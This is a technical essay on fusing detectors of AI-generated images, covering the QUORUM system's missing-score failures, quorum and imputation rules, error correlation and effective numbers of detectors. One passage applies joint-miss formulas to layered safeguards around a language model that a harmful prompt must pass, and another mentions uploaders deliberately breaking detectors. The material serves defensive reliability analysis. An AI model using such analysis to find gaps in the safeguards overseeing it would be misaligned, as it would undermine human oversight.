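They had chosen a stacker that accepts missing values. It adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. At each branching point, a tree compares one score with a cut-off and sends the image left or right. If that score is missing, the image goes in a default direction, which is normally chosen during training to suit the training examples that lack the score.

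The new value did not prevent every silent failure. On Apple's graphics processors, a fault in the PyTorch library made AIDE return NaN for every image. QUORUM did not log these values as failures, so it presented a verdict based on two detectors as if all three had contributed. One document received a score of 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another. QUORUM now gives AIDE a fixed test input at start-up and moves it to the main processor if the output is not a finite number. Such faults matter for security as well as accuracy, and MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists software weaknesses that involve mishandling exceptional conditions.

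### QUORUM with every detector working

On the 2,000 StyleGAN faces, no detector failed. The stacker had an AUC of 0.9896, slightly below the 0.9961 of its best member, the ProGAN version of AIDE. At a threshold of 0.5, each classified 94.7% of the faces correctly, including 81 that the other got wrong. But the stacker wrongly flagged 6.6% of real faces, compared with 0.7% for AIDE. If 1% of images were fake, 13% of the stacker's flags would be correct, compared with 57% of AIDE's.

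AIDE had an advantage on this test because its ProGAN version was trained on images from a GAN, and StyleGAN is also a GAN. The stacker was originally fitted on a separate collection of 67,231 images, which no longer exists. When Singh and colleagues refitted the stacker on the faces and tested it on faces held out from training, its AUC rose to 0.9985 and its accuracy to 98.1%. AIDE with Platt scaling, fitted on the same labels, reached 0.9960 and 96.6%. An earlier draft of their paper concluded that calibrated AIDE beat the stacker, but in that comparison only AIDE had been fitted on the face labels.

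Logistic regression did as well as the refitted trees, with an AUC of 0.9989, so the improvement came from the new labels rather than a complicated combiner. Some of the improvement may come from the difference in JPEG compression between the real and synthetic faces, which a refitted stacker could learn to use.

On a second collection of 80 screenshots, 30 of them AI-generated, the stacker's AUC fell to 0.41 and its accuracy to 50%, below the 62.5% it would have achieved by calling every screenshot genuine. For the stacker and all five individual scores, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC contained 0.5, the value for random guessing. The intervals are too wide to show whether fusion made the drop smaller or larger. But the stacker's interval runs from 0.27 to 0.55, so its near-perfect result on faces clearly did not carry over to the screenshots.

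The detectors may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. They may also have lost a cue, since taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses both real and synthetic images. Singh and colleagues could separate these explanations by re-encoding all the faces identically and scoring them again, but they have not done so.

### Four missing scores and an output of 0.9985

Neither collection produced a missing score, so Singh and colleagues constructed 14 awkward inputs. QUORUM handled most of them normally, including greyscale images, an animated GIF and a truncated PNG file. It correctly reported an error and gave no verdict for the three unreadable files. Two images caused only some of the detectors to fail.

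| Image | Missing scores | Remaining scores | Stacker's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 pixel | 4 of 5 | 0.019 | 0.9985 |
| 4,096 × 3 pixels | 3 of 5 | 0.28 and 0.22 | 0.9991 |

A single-pixel image can't meaningfully be classified as genuine or AI-generated, but the stacker's output contradicted the only evidence it had. Nonescape, the one detector that worked, gave a score close to "genuine", yet the stacker returned near-certainty that the image was AI-generated. QUORUM attached a warning that some detectors had failed, but an operator who used only the stacker's score would have missed it and treated the image as almost certainly AI-generated.

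The default directions caused the error. Singh and colleagues had never trained the stacker on missing scores, so the data had not determined these directions, and nearly all of them happened to point towards "AI-generated". With all five scores missing, the stacker returns 0.9995, and Nonescape's confident score lowered that only to 0.9985. With all five set to 0.0, it returns 0.0006. Replacing each score with that detector's average gives 0.60, much closer to the base rate of 0.5.

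All three versions of AIDE failed on both images because they use the same patch-selection step in preprocessing, which breaks on images with such extreme dimensions. If each version returned no score for 1% of images and the shared step caused every failure, all three scores would be missing for one image in a hundred, compared with one in a million if the failures were independent.

### A quorum of different architectures

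QUORUM withheld a verdict only when every detector failed, so it could give one based on a single detector's score. Singh and colleagues therefore tested two rules that bypass the stacker and need no retraining. The first, a quorum rule, withholds a verdict unless detectors with at least two different architectures return scores. If they do, the second rule averages the available scores.

For the single pixel, only Nonescape returned a score, so the system gave no verdict. For the long, thin image, Nonescape and the Swin classifier both returned scores, which averaged 0.25. Singh and colleagues credit the quorum rule with preventing both errors, but averaging prevented the second, because that image met the quorum and the stacker would still have returned 0.9991.

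Counting architectures is safer than counting scores when deciding whether enough detectors have worked to give a verdict. If Nonescape and the Swin classifier both failed, a rule that required three of the five scores would still allow a verdict based on three scores from AIDE alone. Two architectures can also share a point of failure, such as an image-decoding library, so the count is only a rough guide to how many independent checks remain.

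The operator also has to decide what happens to images that get no verdict. Publishing them automatically has the same effect as recording the crash as "genuine", and lets an uploader evade the system with a file that breaks the detectors. Blocking them would penalise people whose files are merely unusual. Human review avoids both problems if failures are rare. Singh and colleagues' results cannot show how rare failures are in practice, because the 2,080 ordinary images produced none and the team chose the 14 awkward inputs itself.

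### Averaging the remaining scores or filling the gap

Averaging the remaining scores is risky when detectors use different scales. Suppose detector A typically gives 0.05 to genuine images and 0.30 to fakes, while detector B gives 0.50 and 0.95. If A returns no score for a genuine image and B returns none for a fake, the genuine image gets 0.50 and the fake gets 0.30, so the genuine image looks more suspicious.

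Imputation, which replaces a missing score with an estimate, can correct this. If half the images are fake, A's mean score is 0.175 and B's is 0.725. Filling in the missing scores with these means gives the genuine image an average of 0.34 and the fake one 0.51, which restores the right order.

The effect can be large in biometrics. Dale, Jain and Ross (2022), in *On Missing Scores in Evolving Multibiometric Systems*, used NIST scores from two fingerprint and two face comparisons to identify people in a gallery of 517. They simulated retiring one of the four sources, leaving 90% of the comparisons incomplete. The table shows how often the right person ranked first.

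| Method | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|
| Average of the remaining scores | 11.4% |
| Estimate from the other scores, using decision trees | 95.4% |
| Estimate from the other scores, using nearest neighbours | 97.1% |
| Mean or median of the missing source | 98.3% |
| Retrain without the retired source | 99.8% |
| Complete scores | 100% |

The 11.4% probably arose because some people's averages included the retired source and others' did not, so the averages were not comparable. Lost information cannot explain the figure, because dropping the retired source altogether gave 99.8%. An image platform would face the same problem if a detector failed on only some images.

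The mean of a detector's scores also depends on which examples the operator uses to calculate it. In *To Impute or Not*, Dale, Singer and colleagues (2024) found that filling in missing scores generally worked better than averaging the remaining ones across three biometric collections. But genuine matches make up only 0.4% of the comparisons in the NIST collection, so the overall mean is close to a typical impostor's score, and filling a gap with it counts against a genuine user. Dale and colleagues recommend balancing the classes first, even though this reduced the full NIST set from 133,903 comparisons to 1,034.

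Calibration removes this problem for detectors, because a calibrated detector's mean score equals the base rate. In the product rule, a score at the base rate adds no evidence, which is correct when the detector fails at random. If the detectors are calibrated, a logarithmic or linear pool can leave out the failed one, because the remaining scores are already on one scale.

Most of these experiments removed scores at random. Dale and colleagues compared simulated gaps with real ones once, in a collection of eye images where about 30% of the comparisons lacked a score. At a threshold that accepted 0.1% of impostors, the system recognised 81.7% of genuine users with the real gaps and 80.2% with simulated ones, a difference well within the variation between simulations.

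A detector's failure can be evidence about whether an image is fake. If a detector crashes on 2% of fakes and 0.5% of genuine images, a crash is four times as likely on a fake and should quadruple the odds that the image is fake. An operator can estimate that ratio from labelled images, but it will change if uploaders start breaking the detector on purpose.

### Training on missing scores

A stacker can learn to handle missing scores if some are missing from its training data. Singh and colleagues randomly removed half of the scores from the face collection and compared three ways of recording the missing ones. They trained one stacker only on complete scores and the others on data with the same kind of gaps.

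| Missing scores recorded as | Accuracy, trained on complete scores | Accuracy, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| NaN | 73.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.0 | 69.7% | 90.4% |
| The detector's mean | 83.7% | 90.0% |

With complete scores, the accuracy was 98.1%. The choice of filler greatly affected the stacker that had never trained on gaps, but barely affected the others. Even 0.0 worked for those, because the trees could learn that an exact zero usually meant a missing score. However, the gaps were independent, so the training data would rarely include cases where all three versions of AIDE failed while the other detectors worked, which is the pattern the shared preprocessing step produces.

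In *InterFuse*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to combine up to five models that rank payments by risk. The network receives a learned marker for each missing model and a measure of how much data each working model had, so it can distinguish a missing score from a weak one, such as one based on a card's first few transactions. Including the measure of data improved results most for customers and cards with short histories.

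Jiang and colleagues then randomly removed outputs from four models while keeping the output of the model of the current transaction. They measured the share of risky payments ranked in the top 1%. With nothing removed, the network's share was 5.4 percentage points higher than that of a single reference model. The advantage fell to 2.9 points with half the optional outputs removed and to 0.7 points with three-quarters removed. With all four outputs removed, the network did 1.3 points worse than the reference model, which kept all its inputs.

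Singh and colleagues prefer fixed rules such as the quorum, because an operator can train a stacker only on kinds of failure that someone has already thought of. The two approaches are compatible. A stacker trained on common patterns of missing scores can handle routine failures, and a quorum can stop it from giving a verdict when too little evidence remains.

### Finding a broken detector by its disagreements

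Some broken detectors still return scores that look normal. For example, QUORUM's developers found that their code had read the Swin classifier's two labels in the wrong order, so it counted "human" as "AI-generated". Neither a missing-value check nor a quorum would detect this error.

Shicht and Cassuto (2025), in *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference*, look for a faulty ensemble member by comparing the classifiers' yes/no decisions over a batch of inputs. Their simplest method counts how often each classifier differs from the majority of the rest and flags the one that differs most often. They assume that one classifier is faulty and that its decisions are flipped at random with a fixed probability.

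Suppose four independent detectors are each right 90% of the time, and a fault flips 30% of one detector's decisions. Over 200 images, the faulty detector will differ from the majority of the others about 70 times, and each working detector about 31 times. That gap is large enough to identify the faulty detector reliably. On a single image, a disagreement could instead mean that the other detectors were wrong.

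Shicht and Cassuto also tested the method on four neural networks that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. When the fault flipped enough decisions, removing the suspected classifier gave nearly the same accuracy as always removing the faulty one. Without removal, accuracy fell steadily as the fault worsened.

The simplest method always flags one detector as possibly broken, even when they all work. It also tends to flag the weakest detector, which in QUORUM would probably be the Swin classifier. Two of the other methods partly avoid these problems by using each pair's normal rate of agreement, measured beforehand. One of them flags a detector only if the change from normal is large enough, so it can also flag none. But a change in the images, such as the arrival of a new generator, can alter the rates of agreement without any detector breaking.

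The methods are least reliable when several detectors break together. If a fault in the preprocessing shared by AIDE's three versions made them all score every image as real, they would supply the majority of QUORUM's five scores. Nonescape and the Swin classifier would differ from that majority whenever they flagged a fake, and the simplest method would identify one of them as broken.

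## How correlation between errors reduces the gain

Detectors that all work properly can still make errors on the same images, and each shared error reduces the benefit of combining them. The size of the reduction depends mainly on how correlated their errors are.

### Correlation within one true class

To measure how much two detectors' misses overlap, an operator takes only the fakes in a labelled collection and records, for each detector, a 1 for each fake it misses and a 0 for each it catches. The error correlation, φ, is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both detectors miss exactly the same fakes. The operator calculates a separate φ for false alarms from the genuine images, and the two values may not be close. In medicine, for example, *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* notes that the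 correlation between two predictors can be very different in people with a disease and people without it.

Calculating the correlation across fake and genuine images together would count agreement on correct verdicts as dependence. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of fakes and raise false alarms on 1% of genuine images, and their errors are independent within each class. In a collection that is half fake, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.80, because both usually flag the fakes and pass the genuine images. The independence formulas still give the correct benefit of combining the two detectors.

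Correlating errors instead of verdicts removes most, but not all, of this problem. If two detectors each miss half the fakes and wrongly flag 1% of genuine images, again independently within each class, their errors over the whole collection have a correlation of 0.32. Both make nearly all their errors on fakes, so when one errs, the image is probably fake and the other is more likely than usual to have erred too. Two of the AIDE versions have roughly these error rates on the StyleGAN faces.

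### How often two detectors miss the same fake

The joint miss rate of two detectors follows from the definition of correlation. Let m₁ be 1 when detector 1 misses a fake and 0 when it catches it, so that its average is the miss rate p₁, and define m₂ and p₂ in the same way. The product m₁m₂ is 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is φ times the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), which gives

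joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to the layers of protection around a language model, where a harmful prompt succeeds only if every layer lets it through. The identity is exact for two yes/no detectors that examine the same input. It would not describe a system in which one layer rewrites the prompt before passing it to the next.

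For two detectors that each miss 10% of fakes, the joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times φ. The table also uses this formula for false alarms, with a rate of 1% per detector and the assumption that φ is the same in both classes.

| φ | Flag if either flags: misses | Flag if either flags: false alarms | Flag only if both flag: misses | Flag only if both flag: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.99% | 19.0% | 0.01% |
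| 0.3 | 3.7% | 1.69% | 16.3% | 0.31% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 1.40% | 13.6% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% | 10.0% | 1.00% |

As φ rises, the results of both rules move towards those of a single detector. Under the "either" rule, total false alarms fall because more of them overlap, but misses increase, and an operator who picks that rule wants few misses. Correlation increases joint errors by a larger factor when the error is rarer. At φ = 0.6, joint misses are 6.4 times as common as under independence, while joint false alarms are 60 times as common.

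This weakens the evidence from two flags. At φ = 0.6, both detectors flag 86.4% of fakes and 0.60% of genuine images, so two flags multiply the odds that an image is fake by 143, compared with 90 for one flag. On a platform where one image in a thousand is fake, the second flag raises the probability from 8% to only 13%, compared with 89% if the detectors were independent. Schubert, Leap and colleagues (2004) warn in *Quantifying the correlation effects of fused classifiers* that researchers typically assume independence and so overestimate how well fused classifiers will perform.

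Correlation rarely makes a second detector useless, however. At φ = 0.6, the second detector still catches 36% of the fakes that the first one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer lowers the joint miss rate whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. The improvement may not justify the extra false alarms and computation.

Comparing φ between pairs of detectors is also risky, because φ cannot reach 1 when the two detectors in a pair have different miss rates. If one detector misses 10% of fakes and the other misses 1%, the share of fakes that both miss is at most 1%, which gives a φ of 0.30. At that value, the weaker detector catches none of the fakes that the stronger one misses, whereas in the pair from the table, the second detector catches 63% of the first one's misses at the same φ. With three or more detectors, the values of φ for each pair do not determine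 how often all of them miss the same fake.

### The effective number of detectors

Scores need a slightly different measure, because the errors in them vary in size. Suppose that, within one class, each of n detectors' scores has variance σ² and every pair of scores has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

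variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding detectors shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the variance never falls below ρσ². This limit exists because averaging cannot cancel an error that all the detectors make together. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the equivalent term in its analysis as constant as the number of experts grows.

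With k independent detectors, the variance would be σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of detectors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For any positive ρ, it can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Detectors | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

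At a correlation of 0.5, nine detectors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that for estimates with normally distributed errors, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They found the upper limits "remarkably low". Survey statisticians use the same formula, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 book by Leslie Kish.

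The formula assumes that all the detectors are equally good and that every pair has the same correlation. Both assumptions are probably false for QUORUM, which includes three versions of AIDE, but the formula still gives a useful first estimate of what another detector would add.

The effective number also indicates the total weight to give the log-odds when combining them. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, models the members' log-odds as normally distributed within each class. If the members are calibrated, equally accurate and equally correlated, the best weight for each is 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), so the weights add up to the effective number. The correlation therefore determines where the generalised logarithmic pool should lie between the product rule and the ordinary logarithmic pool. For the running example's scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7,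 the combined probability should fall from the product rule's 0.99 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.25 and 0.90 at ρ = 0.5. It should reach the ordinary logarithmic pool's 0.81 only if the detectors are copies of each other.

Kahn tested several rules on simulated forecasts from ten experts, with correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The product rule matched his model when the experts were independent, but got sharply worse as the correlation and the number of experts increased. A simple average of the probabilities did much worse than the model at low correlations and about equally well at 0.5. Kahn generated the forecasts from the distribution his model assumes, which favours the model.

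Large panels are especially sensitive to small correlations. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* models a panel of 40 blood markers for pancreatic cancer, each of which detects 32% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The panel counts the positive markers and uses a cut-off that limits its false-positive rate to 1%. With uncorrelated markers, it would detect at least 99% of cancers. An average correlation of 0.05 lowers that to 94%, and 0.15 lowers it to 84%. By the formula above, 40 markers with these correlations are equivalent to about 14 and 6 uncorrelated markers, respectively.

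Forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic in the United States show a similar effect in practice, although they estimate quantities instead of detecting a class. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) reports that a combination of 28 models had an average error 66% as large as that of a baseline forecast, which repeated the latest figure. The best single model's error was 67% of the baseline's, and the median model's was 87%. The errors of a selection of models had an average correlation of about 0.60, which limits the effective number of models to 1.7.

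They also calculate that 28 independent models, each with 95% of the baseline's error, would have had a combined error of about 3%. That exaggerates the loss from correlation, because averaging divides the variance by 28 but the typical error only by √28, which gives about 18%. With a correlation of 0.60, the same calculation lowers the median model's 87% to 68%, close to the actual 66%. The match may be partly luck, since the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the 66% from forecasts of deaths.

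### When the second detector is weaker

Averaging can make a system worse than its best member if the other members are much weaker, and correlation makes this more likely. Thomas and Narayanaswamy, in *Mathematical Basis of Sensor Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems*, work out the condition for two detectors of network attacks. If the better detector's score has variance σ₁² and the weaker one's has σ₂², their average has a lower variance than the better detector alone only if

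σ₂² < 3σ₁² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

When two detectors' errors are uncorrelated, an equal-weight average of their scores has lower error variance than the better detector alone if the weaker detector's variance is less than three times the better one's. At ρ = 0.6, this limit falls to about 1.5 times. Thomas and Narayanaswamy think separately trained intrusion detectors will almost certainly not have negatively correlated errors, because the detectors agree more often than they disagree. This argument is weak, since two accurate detectors with independent errors would also agree most of the time.

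Choosing the weights can avoid the problem, and a simple model shows how much a second detector can then add. Suppose each detector's scores follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve within each class, scaled so that the standard deviation is 1. The curve for fakes lies δ₁ above the curve for genuine images for detector 1, and δ₂ above it for detector 2. The two scores have correlation ρ within each class. A weighted sum w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ is also Gaussian, so its performance depends only on its separation d, the gap between its two class averages divided by its standard deviation:

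d = (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂)

Equal weights give

d = (δ₁ + δ₂) / √(2(1 + ρ))

The best weights are proportional to δ₁ − ρδ₂ for detector 1 and δ₂ − ρδ₁ for detector 2. Substituting them gives

d² = (δ₁² + δ₂² − 2ρδ₁δ₂) / (1 − ρ²)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two classes, which accounts for correlation. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) uses the same measure to explain Clemen and Winkler's result. Under the model's assumptions, the weighted sum ranks images in the same order as the likelihood ratio, so no other rule based on the two scores can do better.

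Suppose the separations are 2.5 and 1.5, which correspond to AUCs of 0.96 and 0.86. The table shows the results for several correlations, with the weight on detector 1 fixed at 1. The miss rates are for a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine images. Detector 1 alone would miss 43% of fakes at that false-positive rate.

| ρ | Best weight on detector 2 | Separation, best weights | Misses, best weights | Separation, equal weights | Misses, equal weights |
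|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.92 | 28% | 2.83 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.62 | 38% | 2.48 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.50 | 43% | 2.24 | 54% |
| 0.8 | −0.38 | 2.64 | 38% | 2.11 | 59% |
| 0.9 | −0.65 | 3.03 | 24% | 2.05 | 61% |

If the detectors' errors were independent, combining the scores would cut misses from 43% to 28%, and equal weights would achieve nearly all of that reduction. Once the error correlation ρ exceeds 0.28, equal weights do worse than the better detector alone. At ρ = 0.6, the second detector adds nothing even with the best weights.

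The reason becomes clearer when the formula for the best separation is rearranged:

d² = δ₁² + (δ₂ − ρδ₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

The last term is what detector 2 adds. Within either class, an image that scores 1 above the class average on detector 1 tends to score ρ above the class average on detector 2. Fakes score 2.5 higher than genuine images on detector 1, on average, so at ρ = 0.6 this tendency alone would make them score 1.5 higher on detector 2, which is detector 2's entire separation. Once detector 1's score is known, any given score on detector 2 is therefore as likely for a fake as for a genuine image. In general, this happens when ρ equals δ₂/δ₁, so a weaker second detector becomes redundant at a lower correlation.

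### Subtracting a correlated detector

Above ρ = 0.6, the best separation in the table rises again, and the weight on the weaker detector becomes negative. At ρ = 0.9, most of the variation within each class affects both detectors alike. For example, both scores might rise when an image is heavily compressed, whether or not it is fake. The weaker detector's score would then mainly measure compression, and subtracting part of it from the better detector's score would remove much of the shared error.

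Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives a formula that extends this to m detectors. If their separations have mean μ and variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ, the best possible separation satisfies

d² = mμ² / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) + mv / (1 − ρ)

The first term is the effective number of detectors times μ², which shrinks as the correlation grows. The second term grows with the correlation, but it is zero unless some detectors are better than others. So when the detectors are equally good, a higher positive correlation always reduces the benefit of combining them. When they are not, the best weights can use the differences between them to cancel shared errors.

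This gain depends on the correlation staying high. Weights fitted at ρ = 0.9 give a separation of 3.03. If the correlation then falls to 0.8, the same weights give 2.46, slightly less than the better detector achieves alone. If it falls to 0.6, they give 1.90, and at a 1% false-alarm rate the system misses 67% of fakes. With equal weights, a lower correlation would have improved the results. A negative weight can also cause misses when the weaker detector improves. If that detector learns to recognise a new generator, its higher scores for those fakes make the combined system less likely to flag them.

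The correlation is also hard to estimate well enough. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that the number of examples needed to learn a nearly optimal combination can grow exponentially with the number of experts if their signals may depend on each other in any way. If the signals are conditionally independent, the number sufficient for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of experts. The Gaussian model is much simpler, since it has only one correlation per pair, but small samples are a problem there too. In a medical setting, *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* reports that small samples make the best weights vary widely, and that there is little potential gain from combining markers with correlations of 0.7 or more.

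Forbidding negative weights is a common precaution. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) cites a finding that highly correlated forecasts are likely to get negative weights unless they are forbidden. It also explains that, when the weights must sum to 1, forbidding negative ones has the same effect as reducing some of the estimated covariances before choosing the weights. This limits how far the combination relies on very high estimated correlations. In the Gaussian example at ρ = 0.9, the restriction would give the weaker detector zero weight and the system a separation of 2.5, so the operator would give up a real gain for stability. When data are scarce, Wang and colleagues recommend going further by either ignoring the covariances or using the simple average.

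### Nine language models worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective number for a panel of nine language models from seven developers. The models, called judges, classified text, so they stand in here for detectors of fakes or attacks. In MNLI and SNLI, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, it chose the likelier of two explanations for a pair of events. Kohli used 1,000 items for each of these three tasks and counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. In a fourth task, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, and each item had a fixed correct answer.

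Kohli recorded each judge's errors, averaged φ over all 36 pairs of judges and put the result into the formula for the effective number. Kohli then used a simulation to estimate how accurate the majority vote would have been if the judges had erred independently. For the three tasks with human labels, the judges' error rates in the simulation varied with how much people disagreed about an item.

| Task | Effective number of judges | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
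|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel beat the best judge only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. This comparison favours the best judge, because Kohli used the correct answers to pick it. An operator without labels would not know which judge to trust, and the panel did beat the average judge on MNLI, whose accuracy was 67.5%. But that gain is small for nine judges, since three independent judges with that accuracy would have reached at least 75% by majority vote.

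On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Extra judges added little, since a typical set of five had an effective number of only 1.96 independent judges. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone improved the majority's accuracy.

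Using models from different developers reduced the correlation only slightly. On MNLI, the average φ was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average φ from 0.39 to 0.46. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* also cites research that found that the errors of more capable models correlate more strongly.

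Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous items, on which good judges could reasonably prefer another answer. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22 fewer than half the people supported the "correct" answer. But ambiguity cannot explain all the shared errors, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. RewardBench, which did not rely on a human majority, had the lowest effective number.

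Kohli's main figures also combine the true classes, which can make φ too high or too low. On MNLI, the effective number was 1.90, 2.40 and 1.85 within the three classes and 2.18 overall, so combining them made the judges look more independent than they were in two of the three. This can happen when some judges make most of their errors in one class and others make most of theirs in another.

Kohli also tried to improve on the majority vote by weighting the judges. Weights based on accuracy changed the results by at most 0.2 percentage points. Weights based on the correlations raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI, even though Kohli chose these weights using the correct answers for other items. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme could get a third independent vote from such a panel. This is too strong as a general rule, as the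 Gaussian example shows, because the effective number limits only equally weighted averages. But failures like the one on AlphaNLI are to be expected when weights depend on estimated correlations.

People may be slow to notice how little a panel's agreement is worth. In experiments that Sorkin describes, volunteers decided whether a display contained a signal, with advice from simulated team members. They gave slightly too much weight to groups whose members were individually more accurate and agreed more with each other, even when those groups provided no more information than the others.

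## Shared causes and the chance that every detector misses

With three or more detectors, the joint miss rate, which is the share of fakes that every detector misses, depends on why the detectors fail together as well as on their pairwise correlations. Detectors from unrelated teams can fail for the same reason if some fakes are hard for any detector, if the teams trained on the same images, or if their software shares a component, as AIDE's three versions do. An attacker can also create a common cause on purpose. Some of the clearest early evidence comes from software engineering, where people hoped that programs written separately would fail independently.

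### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and the system runs every version and follows the majority. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models write code cheaply. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two such programs. Engineers who calculated the reliability of these systems assumed that the versions fail independently.

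Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program that had passed several million tests.

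The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. The table shows how many inputs caused several programs to fail at once, and how many would be expected to if the programs failed independently at their individual rates.

| Versions failing on the same input | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 126 | 1,255 |
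| Three or more | Fewer than 1 | 704 |
| Eight | 0 | 2 |

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared university did not explain the overlap. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

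Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the code, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision of the test. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as 0. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

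Knight and Leveson suggest two plausible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Testing may also remove one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, leaving a higher proportion of shared faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce such faults.

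Redundancy still helped. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average. The counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen versions would fail on the same input about 37 times in a million, so a vote among three would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million.

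The experiment covered one short program, written mostly by people with less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming disputed it so strongly that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

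### When some inputs are harder for everyone

Independent work does not guarantee independent failures, and Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why with a simple model. Applied to detectors, it starts from all the detectors that teams might build for a task. Let θ(x) be the share of them that would miss a particular fake x. An operator picks n detectors from this population at random, each without regard to the others. For that one fake, their misses are independent, each with probability θ(x). Averaging over all fakes gives

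joint miss rate of n detectors = average of θ(x)ⁿ

For two detectors, the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

joint miss rate of two detectors = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average miss rate. The misses are independent only if the variance is zero, which means every fake is equally hard to detect. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing a pair of coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

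Shared causes raise the chance that every detector misses by a larger factor as the number of detectors grows. Suppose each detector misses 2% of clean fakes and 18% of heavily compressed ones, and half the fakes are of each kind. The average miss rate is 10%. Two detectors both miss 1.64% of fakes, compared with 1% if their errors were independent, even though the correlation between their errors is only 0.07. Five detectors all miss about 0.009%, which is nine times the independent figure.

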